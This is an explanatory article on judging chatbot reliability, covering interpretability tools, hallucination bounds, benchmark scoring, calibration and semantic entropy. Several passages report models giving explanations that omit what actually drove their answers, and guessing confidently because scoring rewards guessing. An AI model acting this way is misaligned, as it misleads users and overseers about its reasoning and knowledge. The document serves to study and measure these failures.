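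$$\mathcal{L} = \text{average of } \lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2, \qquad z = \text{AV}(h)$$

Here *h* is the activation, *z* is the description from the verbalizer (AV), and AR is the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by adjusting its output toward the original activation. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write descriptions like the ones the reconstructor could use best.

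The formula doesn't require the text to make sense to a person, so the modules could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both modules on ordinary text summaries written by another Claude model. Without this step, the verbalizer's descriptions were nonsense. The researchers then penalised the verbalizer for straying too far from its earlier style.

The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

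$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

The denominator is the error from always guessing the average activation, *h̄*. If that error is 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. After the initial training on summaries, the fraction was typically 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This doesn't mean that 60% to 80% of the statements in a description are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions often contain false details that fit the theme. For a text about a dynasty, for example, a description might name a king the text doesn't mention. The training method probably encourages this. The activations for two kings of the same dynasty are presumably similar, so a description that names the wrong king helps the reconstructor more than one that names no king. The researchers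 therefore look for themes instead of details, and trust a claim more when it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

The descriptions can still lead to real discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another language to messages written in English. Descriptions of its activations suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. This idea led the researchers to faulty training examples that confirmed it. Someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

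Researchers can also test a description by editing it. The team returned to the rhyme about the carrot and the starving rabbit, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. The description at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit, so they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. The model then often ended the poem with "mouse" or "house", though the method worked only about half the time and some of the lines were odd. This is decent evidence that the rabbit in the description corresponded to something in the model's plan, but not that the rest of the description was accurate.

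A description from a second model therefore shares a weakness with a model's own account, because both come from systems that learned to write plausible text. But a reconstructor has checked the description against the activation, however loosely, while nothing checks a chatbot's explanation of its own answer.

### Trying the explanation on new questions

A user who has only the chatbot can still test an explanation by checking whether its implications hold for other questions. If the model claims a certain fact decided its answer, changing that fact should change the answer, and changing something the explanation treats as irrelevant should not. For example, a user who mentioned an opinion in the question can ask again without it, or with the opposite opinion. If the answer changes to match the opinion but the explanation cites only the evidence, the explanation has left out the opinion's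 influence.

In the language-switching case, the researchers tested the obvious explanation for one of the Russian replies by changing a single word. The user's message mentioned vodka, but when they replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

Yanda Chen and colleagues turned this kind of test into a measurement in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). Suppose a model says that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to say the same of sparrows, penguins and ostriches. If it says "yes" for sparrows and "no" for the other two, only one of the reader's three predictions is correct. The explanation's precision is the share of correct predictions, in this case one third. The researchers found that precision was low for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and that explanations people found more plausible were not more precise.

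Precision can also look better than it is when the questions are easy. Most readers could guess what a chatbot will answer about sparrows without any explanation. A fair test uses questions on which readers would otherwise be unsure or would expect a different answer, such as questions about penguins.

Even a good score doesn't show how the model works. The schoolbook account of 36 + 59 predicts the answer to every sum the model gets right, because carrying the one gives the same total as combining a rough estimate with a last digit. A wrong answer may also fit both methods, since 85 could result from forgetting to carry or from a rough estimate that is ten too low. Researchers could distinguish the two methods only by experimenting on the activations.

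A precise explanation also doesn't make the answers true. If the model had also answered "yes" for penguins and ostriches, its explanation would have predicted every answer correctly, but two of the three answers would have been wrong.

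## Judging when a fluent answer is likely to be false

A chatbot states a wrong birthday as smoothly as a right one, so the wording of an answer is little help in deciding whether to believe it. The kind of question is a better guide, because some kinds often lead language models to hallucinate, that is, to present something false or unsupported as fact. A reader who recognises these kinds can estimate the risk before checking anything. Researchers understand the risk best for rare facts that follow no rule, such as Adam Kalai's birthday, for which DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates.

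### Facts that appear only once

Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. If the date wasn't in a model's training text, the model has to guess among 365 possibilities, ignoring leap years. How often it has to guess depends on how many questions are about people whose birthdays were missing from that text.

A method that goes back to Alan Turing gives a good estimate of how much a text leaves out. Suppose a text mentions birthdays ten times. Five mentions are of Einstein's, three are of Marie Curie's, and the other two come from the obituaries of two little-known people. Two of the ten mentions are of birthdays that appear only once, so the method gives a 20% chance that the next mention will be of somebody new. The reasoning is that a text with many facts that appear only once probably leaves out many others.

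Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned this estimate into a minimum rate of hallucination. For at least 99% of possible training texts,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; s - \delta - \frac{300\,F}{H} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here *s* is the share of facts that appear exactly once, *F* is the number of true facts, *H* is the number of plausible falsehoods of the same kind, *n* is the number of training documents, and δ measures miscalibration. Calibrated here means that the model produces pieces of information roughly as often as they occur in natural text. Pretraining pushes a model toward calibration, because correcting any consistent mismatch would improve its predictions.

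The other assumptions favor the model. The training text contains no errors, each document states at most one fact, and the documents are independent samples from an unchanging source. The main restriction is that all claims missing from the text must be equally likely, on average, to be true, so the model has no basis for choosing between them.

This first version works best for elaborate facts, such as who ate what for lunch, where and why, because the false versions vastly outnumber the true ones. It doesn't work for birthdays. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the third term alone is 300/364, or 82%. Subtracting that from 20% gives a negative number, so this version sets no useful minimum for birthdays.

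In 2025, Kalai and colleagues fixed this and extended the result to models that receive questions and can reply "I don't know". They assume that each question has one right answer, picked at random and unrelated to the answers to other questions. With 99% probability, the error rate is then at least

$$s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, *N* is the number of training examples, and *s* is the share of those examples that are the only one to answer their question. Take a text with 100 million birthday mentions, 20% of them one-offs. The second term is 2/364, or about 0.5%, and the third is about 1.5%. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore get at least 18% of birthday questions wrong, provided people ask about birthdays in the same proportions as the text mentions them. With only 10,000 mentions,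 the third term would be 90%, and the formula would tell us nothing.

Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate in producing answers is at least about twice its error rate in judging them. For example, suppose a test consists of birthday claims, half of them true and half false, and the model accepts a date if it gives that date a probability above 1 in 364. If the model knows nothing about a person, it gives every date a probability of 1 in 365, so it rejects them all, including the right one. If such people account for 20% of the true claims, the model wrongly rejects those claims, which make up 10% of the whole test. Its error rate in producing answers is therefore at least about 20%.

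None of this applies to facts that follow a rule. A model that has learned to compare numbers can identify 572 as smaller than 120,523 without having seen that pair. The bound also gives no reason to expect errors on facts repeated many times in the training text, such as Einstein's birthday, which models seldom get wrong.

### Why models guess when they could decline

The bound applies to a model fresh from pretraining, which imitates text where people mostly state facts and seldom admit ignorance. It doesn't prove that a chatbot must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it used a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program isn't calibrated in the sense above, because "I don't know" appears far more often in its replies than in ordinary text.

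Giving up calibration does not by itself prevent false statements. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, look at how much probability a model gives to statements that were not in its training text. If true statements are rare and every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, a model that produces unseen statements will very probably produce false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. Adding more training text doesn't remove the problem as long as the model keeps producing unseen statements. So for arbitrary facts, a model has to abstain when it has no basis for an answer.

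Post-training could teach a model to decline when it is unsure, but the usual way of scoring models rewards guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 points on average, while declining earns 0. Even guessing someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores slightly higher on average than admitting ignorance. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine scored this way, and the tenth gave only partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

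Penalties change the calculation. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the same guess earns 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so declining is better. A guess with an 80% chance still earns 0.2. The break-even point is 75%, and in general a penalty of

$$\frac{t}{1-t}$$

makes guessing worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above *t*. Kalai and colleagues propose that the main benchmarks state such a threshold in the instructions for each question, as some school exams do.

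A model's accuracy score doesn't show how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. On right answers alone, o4-mini ranks slightly higher, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. If each right answer added one point and each wrong answer subtracted one, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

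The comparison shows that developers can greatly reduce guessing while losing few right answers. It doesn't show how much of the remaining guessing comes from benchmark scoring. Kalai and colleagues argue from what a test-taker should do to get the highest mark, and they didn't retrain a model under different scoring to see what changed.

### Too many facts for the memory

Chatbots are well known for inventing references, and a court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting cases that a chatbot had made up. Rarity does not fully explain these errors. Kalai and Vempala note that authors and libraries list the same titles in many places, so few titles should appear only once in a large text. They suggest that one cause may be limited capacity, since a model's weights have to hold a great deal besides titles.

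In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) work out how limited memory should affect a model's answers by reducing the problem to a membership test. A small random selection from a huge set of plausible claims is true. The model sees all the true claims in training and stores what it can about them. It then receives one claim at a time and reports its confidence, between 0 and 1, that the claim is true. The training data contains no errors and leaves out no true claims, so a model with unlimited memory would be right every time.

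Training penalises a confidence of *x* by −ln *x* when the claim is true and by −ln(1 − *x*) when it is false, so confident mistakes are expensive. We might expect a model that is short of memory to forget some facts, or to become less sure of everything. Guo and Li prove that the best strategy is neither of these. The model should give every true claim the same high confidence and give most false claims a confidence of zero. The remaining false claims should get exactly the same high confidence as the true ones. When true claims are rare, the share of false claims in this last group, *q*, depends only on the memory available:

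$$\text{memory per fact} = \log_2 \frac{1}{q}\ \text{bits}$$

With 10 bits per fact, *q* is 1/1,024, so the model can't distinguish about a thousand in every million false claims from facts. Each extra bit per fact halves that number, but no finite amount of memory brings it to zero.

A doorman who remembers only the initials of the people on a guest list is in a similar position. He lets in every guest, along with any stranger who shares a guest's initials. He has no reason to be less sure about those strangers, because he remembers nothing that distinguishes them from the guests. If he remembered more letters of each name, he would keep more strangers out.

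For the same reason, raising the confidence threshold doesn't help a model that follows this strategy. Any threshold low enough to accept the facts also accepts the false claims that share their score. A model can accept far fewer false claims if it gives up some of the facts. By Guo and Li's formula for yes-or-no decisions, a model with an average of 10 bits per fact that accepts every true claim would also accept about one in a thousand false ones. If it rejected half of the true claims, it could remember the other half in far more detail and cut that rate to one in four million. Developers of a model with limited memory therefore have to choose between letting it forget some facts and letting it be confident in some false claims, and the usual training penalty favours the second option.

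To test the prediction, Guo and Li trained small transformers to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The models gave some strings that were not on the list the same high confidence as strings that were. Guo and Li then trained Qwen3.5-2B, an open model with about 2 billion weights, on 10,000 real or invented identification numbers, including the ISBNs of published books. The balance between memory and error came within 14% to 22% of the theoretical best. Putting more emphasis on recognising true items also made the small models accept many more false ones.

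These models only classified claims as true or false. A chatbot has to compose an answer, and it has far more weights. But it uses most of them for language, reasoning and other knowledge, so the memory left for any one family of arbitrary facts could still be small. The theorem explains why confident errors on familiar subjects are possible, but it can't predict how common they are because nobody has measured this memory in a commercial chatbot.

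### Names that sound familiar

Through interpretability research, Anthropic found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that make the model decline to answer. These features are active by default in a conversation, but other features, which represent known people and things, suppress them when the model recognises a name. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't recognise, it replies that it has no record of such a player.

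The researchers tested this by switching on the "known" features while the model processed the question about Batkin. The model then answered quite consistently that Batkin plays chess. *Do I Know This Entity?* reports similar directions in other models, found with sparse autoencoders. Strengthening the "unknown" directions made a model refuse questions about people and things it knew, while strengthening the "known" directions made it invent details about ones it didn't know.

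The mechanism can also fail without any interference. When someone asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it gave the title of a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy didn't write. A model can recognise a person without knowing a particular fact about them, and here the familiar name was enough to suppress the refusal even though the model couldn't produce a correct title.

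Chatbot answers may be most likely to be false when they concern moderately well-known people. A model is likely to give the main facts about Einstein correctly and to decline questions about a completely unfamiliar name. A moderately well-known name can be familiar enough for the model to attempt an answer, but not well known enough for the answer to be right. Kalai may be an example. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, all three gave a wrong title and a wrong year. However, nobody has traced how the chatbots produced those answers, and the process that determines whether a model answers may differ in other models.

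### Facts that are stored but hard to reach

A model can give a wrong answer even when it contains the fact. For example, it may fail to name Oasis when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but answer correctly when asked where Oasis played its first gig. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) examines how common such failures are.

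The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten questions about each. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the answer appeared, then had it either complete the sentence or answer a question. They counted the fact as stored if the model succeeded in more than half of eight attempts at either task. To test whether the model could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the article, two in the original direction and two reversed. They counted the fact as recalled if the model got all four right more than half the time.

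By this measure, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of all the facts without written reasoning, and 11% or 12% with it. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most 20% of those it hadn't stored. This benefit is a little surprising because the questions don't require several steps. Calderon and colleagues think the extra text helps the model recall the fact, much as a person may recall a forgotten name by thinking of related things.

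Rarity affected recall more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it could directly recall 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Reversing the question also reduced recall. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. When given a choice of answers, most models did at least as well on the reversed questions, so they had stored the link between the two names in both directions.

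The gap between storage and recall partly results from how they are defined. A model passed the storage test if it succeeded at either of two tasks with a helpful passage in front of it, but it had to answer four questions to pass the recall test. Wikipedia is also a favourable source because many other sites copy it. A model is much more likely to lack a date that appeared only once, in a local obituary.

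An experiment on small models separates learning a fact from being able to retrieve it. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) invented countries and capitals and taught them to two copies of a model with 410 million weights. One copy had already been trained on other capitals in plain statements only, and the second in five formats, including questions and commands. Both copies then received the same training on the invented capitals, in plain statements. When prompted with "The capital of X is", both were right more than 99% of the time. When prompted with the list entry "- Capital of X:", a format that was in neither copy's training, the first copy was right 0% of the time and the second 97.7%.

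Training the first copy four times as long on the new capitals made no difference. Earlier practice helped even when it paired every country with the wrong capital, because the model was learning how a request leads to an answer. Large chatbots have presumably had plenty of this practice. Calderon and colleagues found that rewording a question had no significant effect in any of their 13 models, so someone who doubts an answer has more to gain from turning on the model's reasoning than from rephrasing the question.

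### Is a wrong answer at least close?

A wrong answer does less harm when it is close to the right one, but models' wrong answers vary in how close they are. They tend to be the right kind of thing, such as a date for a birthday or an academic-sounding title for a dissertation. For Kalai's dissertation, GPT-4o gave a similar subject, the right university and a date one year off. DeepSeek and Llama named different wrong universities, and their dates were off by four and six years respectively. DeepSeek-V3's three birthday guesses were all in the wrong season. We shouldn't expect wrong answers about arbitrary facts to be close, because a model that hasn't learned a birthday has no information to bring its guess near the true date.

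There is better evidence that models confuse similar people. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on short descriptions that fitted two scientists, plus a fact that ruled one out. For example, a description might fit both Einstein and Enrico Fermi until it says the person did not formulate special relativity. Across 2,925 questions with only the two names to choose from, models from four companies picked the wrong scientist between 2.5% and 37% of the time. In many of these errors, the model could correctly answer a separate question about the deciding fact. Hu and colleagues believe that a strong association, such as that between relativity and Einstein, can outweigh a "not" in the text.

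The same tendency affects everyday questions. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 questions of this type, the error rate was 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. An answer is therefore more likely to be false when one detail in the question reverses the usual answer, even if every fact in the question is familiar.

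The scientist experiment can't show that wrong answers are generally close to the truth, because the researchers chose a similar person as the only alternative. Showing that would require collecting wrong answers to open questions and measuring how far off they were. Until someone does this, it's safer not to assume that a doubtful date or name is approximately right.

### What the latest models get wrong

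Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. A model gains a point for each right answer, loses one for each wrong answer and gets zero when it declines to answer. Scores range from −100 to 100. In the October 2026 version, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46, although Claude Fable 5.1 gives the most right answers, at 68%.

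The published figures imply roughly how often two of these models were wrong and how often they held back. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46 and got 68% of the questions right, so it was wrong on about 22%. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 and had a "hallucination rate" of 11%, meaning that 11% of the responses that weren't right were wrong answers and the rest were refusals or partial answers. It therefore got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong.

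| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong | about 22% | about 5% |
| Declined or partly answered | about 10% | about 37% |
| Score if errors cost nothing | 68 | about 59 |
| Score if each error costs 1 point | 46 | 54 |
| Score if each error costs 3 points | about 2 | about 45 |

Which model is better depends on how much a mistake matters. Someone who checks every answer anyway may prefer the model that is right more often. For someone who already has an answer, the more useful figure is the share of definite answers that are wrong. That share is about one in four for Claude Fable 5.1 and one in fourteen for Gemini 4 Carbon.

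The hallucination rate alone can mislead. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest, at 4%, but a model that declined every question would score 0% and be useless. These figures also come from hard questions, since Artificial Analysis removed the ones that had become too easy for current models. The share of wrong answers should be far lower on widely repeated facts, such as the capital of Texas. It could be higher for an obscure person's birthday, unless the model declines or looks the date up.

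## Measuring how confident the model is

A benchmark can show that about one in four of a model's definite answers to hard questions is wrong, but not which ones. To pick them out, a user needs a number that tends to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Such a number can come from four sources, which differ a good deal in what they require of the user.

| Signal | Access it needs | What it costs |
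|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The provider's list of probabilities, or the weights | Almost nothing, since the model has already computed them |
| Stated confidence | A chat window | One extra request |
| Agreement between repeated answers | A chat window | Several answers instead of one, plus the work of comparing them |
| A probe that reads activations | The weights of an open model | Thousands of labelled examples for training, then almost nothing per answer |

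### Token probabilities depend on the wording

Suppose a model names Austin as the capital of Texas 90% of the time. Half of those replies read "Austin" and the other half "It's Austin". Each wording has a probability of 45%, so someone who looked up the probability of either reply would think the model was less than half sure. If the model always used the same wording, that probability would be 90%, even though the model would be no more likely to name Austin. Adding the two probabilities fixes the problem here, but an answer that takes a full sentence can be worded in thousands of ways.

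Length causes a similar problem, because the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Twenty tokens at 95% each give 36%. Researchers often correct for length by taking a kind of average (the geometric mean), which brings the figure back to 95%. But this average can be high even when an important token is doubtful. With nineteen tokens at 99% and one at 20%, the average is 91%, and the doubtful token may be the date that the user asked for.

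Measured confidence also depends on where in the reply it is measured. Each token's probability is conditional on the earlier tokens, so once a model has picked a wrong first name, the matching surname may follow with near certainty. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) compared smaller Qwen3 models with a larger one as they wrote long factual replies. At the first false claim, the uncertainty in the smaller model's token probabilities jumped, then fell by half within one token. The smaller model's disagreement with the larger one took three to five tokens to halve.

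Multiple-choice questions avoid most of these difficulties because the whole answer is one letter, so many studies of confidence use them. But people seldom ask chatbots multiple-choice questions.

### What calibration means

A model is calibrated if 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right, and the same holds at every other confidence level. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. That gap is too large to be bad luck, because a calibrated model would get about 90 right and chance would rarely move the count by more than six.

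Calibration describes a set of answers, not any single answer. A calibrated model is wrong one time in ten when its confidence is 90%, so one wrong answer at that level doesn't show that the model is miscalibrated.

To measure calibration across all levels, researchers sort answers into bands by confidence and average the gaps:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{confidence}_b-\text{accuracy}_b\big|$$

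Here *n* is the number of answers in band *b* and *N* is the total. If the same model also gave 100 answers at 60% confidence and got 60 right, its error would be half of 20 points plus half of 0, or 10 points.

Confidence figures can have a low error and still not help a user find the wrong answers. This model, which got 130 of 200 answers right, could bring its error to zero by stating 65% every time. Researchers therefore also measure how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones, usually with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

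The Brier score combines both qualities. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. For the 100 answers at 90%, the score is (70 × 0.1² + 30 × 0.9²)/100 = 0.25. Stating 50% for every answer would also have scored 0.25, while stating 70% would have scored 0.21.

### Asking the model how sure it is

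The easiest way to gauge a model's confidence is to ask the model for an estimate. The model generates a figure such as "90%" token by token, like the rest of its reply, so the figure may not match the probabilities it used to generate the answer.

Some models estimate fairly well how likely their answers are to be correct. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. A quarter of the questions were meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a certain day. Guessing among four options and stating 25% each time gives a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models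 scored worse than guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and nearly all its estimates were either close to 25% or above 80%. Brier scores depend on accuracy as well as calibration, so the ranking partly reflects which models answered more questions correctly.

Models that state similar confidence can differ widely in accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models to read values from images of charts, with 102 scored answers per model. GPT-5.6-sol stated an average confidence of 97.9 out of 100 and was right 97.1% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 97.8 and was right 84.3% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was also right 97.1% of the time but stated only 89.3, so it was underconfident.

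Good calibration on one task also doesn't guarantee it on another. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open geometry problems that it thought it had at least an even chance of solving, and estimate that chance for each. After the researchers removed flawed and already solved problems, 87 remained. The estimates averaged 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model solved nine. Solving nine open problems is remarkable, but the forecasts were very poor. Their Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 the model would have scored by stating 50% for every problem. Part of the gap may come from how the list was made, since selecting problems that a model rates highly tends to pick out the ones it overrates.

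The estimates still helped to sort the problems, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, and only five of the other 70. Someone deciding where to spend effort could use the ranking and ignore the percentages.

### What post-training does to calibration

Models that have only been pretrained are often well calibrated. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked each question 50 times, treated replies such as "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer, and used the share of replies giving the most common answer as the model's confidence. They tested models from four families, with half a billion to about 70 billion weights. Nearly all the pretrained versions were well calibrated when they answered without written reasoning, and the small ones were about as well calibrated as the large ones.

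Pretraining tends to correct any consistent mismatch, such as 70% confidence in answers that are right only 60% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that this should work for whole answers when the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each one. It can probably do this when asked for a capital city, but not when asked for a long calculation, and they found that written reasoning disrupted calibration in maths. On school-level problems, the pretrained models became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it often appeared in well under 100% of the 50 replies.

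Post-training often uses a different objective from pretraining, and calibration usually gets worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after post-training on a multiple-choice test, using token probabilities to measure confidence. On average, accuracy rose by about 5 points and calibration error by about 16. The error rose from 4.0 to 13.7 points in Qwen3 30B and from 10.3 to 24.5 in Gemma 3 27B. Most of the increase in error came from the training itself, and a smaller part came from presenting the question as a chat. Asking the models to state their confidence gave the same overall result. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison on Claude or GPT because their pretrained versions aren't public.

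The researchers also found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own earlier reply than when the identical answer appeared in the user's message. When models stated their confidence as a percentage, the difference averaged 18 points. Moving the answer into the user's message made the models better calibrated. A user can try something similar by pasting an answer into a new conversation and asking how likely it is to be right, although this uses the model as a grader, which has its own weaknesses.

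Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which developers use to train reasoning models, tends to make overconfidence worse. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that models' overconfidence grows as their confidence rises during such training. The choice of reward seems to matter a great deal. In the experiments of *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), small models rewarded only for right answers became the most overconfident, while those trained with a reward based on the Brier score were well calibrated.

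If a model is rewarded only for right answers, it loses nothing by stating 100% confidence every time. Under a Brier penalty, an answer with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.25 on average if the model states 90%, and 0.21 if it states 70%. The average penalty is lowest when the model states the answer's actual chance of being right.

Even a good reward may teach a model little if the model states only a few different confidence values. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models mostly state a few high values before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already does, so a model that rarely states 40% gets few chances to learn when 40% is right. Wang and colleagues first trained the models on examples with confidence spread over the whole range.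 This reduced calibration error on 16 benchmarks and left accuracy about the same.

### Repeated answers, grouped by meaning

Asking the same question several times avoids the problem of wording if someone compares the replies' meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) turned this comparison into a measurement in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, to find errors that change for no good reason between attempts. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes correctly named the mutation KRAS G12C and sometimes wrongly named G12D.

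The method samples ten answers to the question. A language model then checks pairs of answers to see whether each implies the other. If both implications hold, the two answers go into the same group. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

$$H=-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Here *p* is the share of answers in group *k*. Suppose six of ten replies about someone's birthday give 3 July in various wordings, three give 15 June and one gives 1 January. The three terms are 0.6 × 0.51 = 0.31, 0.3 × 1.20 = 0.36 and 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.23, so the entropy is about 0.90 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If all ten replies gave 3 July, there would be one group with a share of 1, and the entropy would be zero. The three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai were all different, so their entropy is 1.10 nats, the maximum for three answers.

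These clusters are groups of answers that software forms after the model has finished writing. They are unrelated to the popular idea that a network stores its facts in clusters. Ten answers split into groups of 6, 3 and 1 would have the same entropy whatever arrangement of neurons produced them.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Its AUROC averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy computed from token probabilities without grouping. The models, which included Llama 2 and Falcon, were small or old by current standards. A simpler version, which only counts the answers in each group, worked about as well as the standard one, which also uses the probability of each reply. A person can run the simpler version by hand, by asking a chatbot the same question repeatedly and counting the answers in each group.

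Grouping answers takes judgement. A model asked for the launch date of a television service sometimes replied "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The software put these in separate groups, so a right answer looked doubtful. Long replies are even harder to group, since two biographies of the same person may mention different things. For these, the researchers split a biography into separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of fresh answers to those questions.

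Later methods try to avoid all-or-nothing grouping. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) describes two, Kernel Language Entropy and Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy, which use degrees of similarity between answers. A third, Semantic Energy, also uses numbers from near the end of the network, which requires access to the model. Other researchers train a small classifier to predict semantic entropy from the model's activations, which avoids sampling but is somewhat less accurate. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) instead describes a way to train the model so that its sampled answers agree more when they are right.

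How well semantic entropy works depends heavily on the test. In *BEACON* (2026), it reached an AUROC of 0.595 by itself, while a detector that combined it with 30 other measurements reached 0.825 in its best run. Semantic entropy also misses many false claims that follow from earlier ones. In Chakrabarti's experiments, an 8-billion-weight model was about 1.7 times as likely to make an unsupported claim after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. There were nearly four times as many of these follow-on claims as first false claims in a run, but their semantic entropy was roughly 30% lower. For example, if a biography has already named the wrong university for someone, the model can give quite consistent answers about which department they joined there.

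### Probes for truth

The activations may contain information about an answer's accuracy that never reaches the text. A linear probe is a simple way to look for it. It multiplies each number in the running state *h* by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

Here σ is a function that squeezes any number into that range. Researchers find *w* and *b* by training on examples already labelled true or false, without changing the language model.

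Probes look almost perfect on simple statements. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) tests them on lists of capitals, chemical symbols, authors and planets. Each fact appears once with the right ending, such as "Paris" after "The capital of France is", and once with a wrong one, such as "Berlin". Probes separated the two with an AUROC of at least 0.998. But "Berlin" is also an unlikely word there, so a probe that detected only unlikely words would do well too. Such a probe could miss a chatbot's own mistakes, which are often words that the model rated as likely.

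A better test is whether a probe works on new subjects. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and descriptions of ethical or unethical behaviour. A probe trained on any one kind scored above 0.95 on that kind and worked well on the other four.

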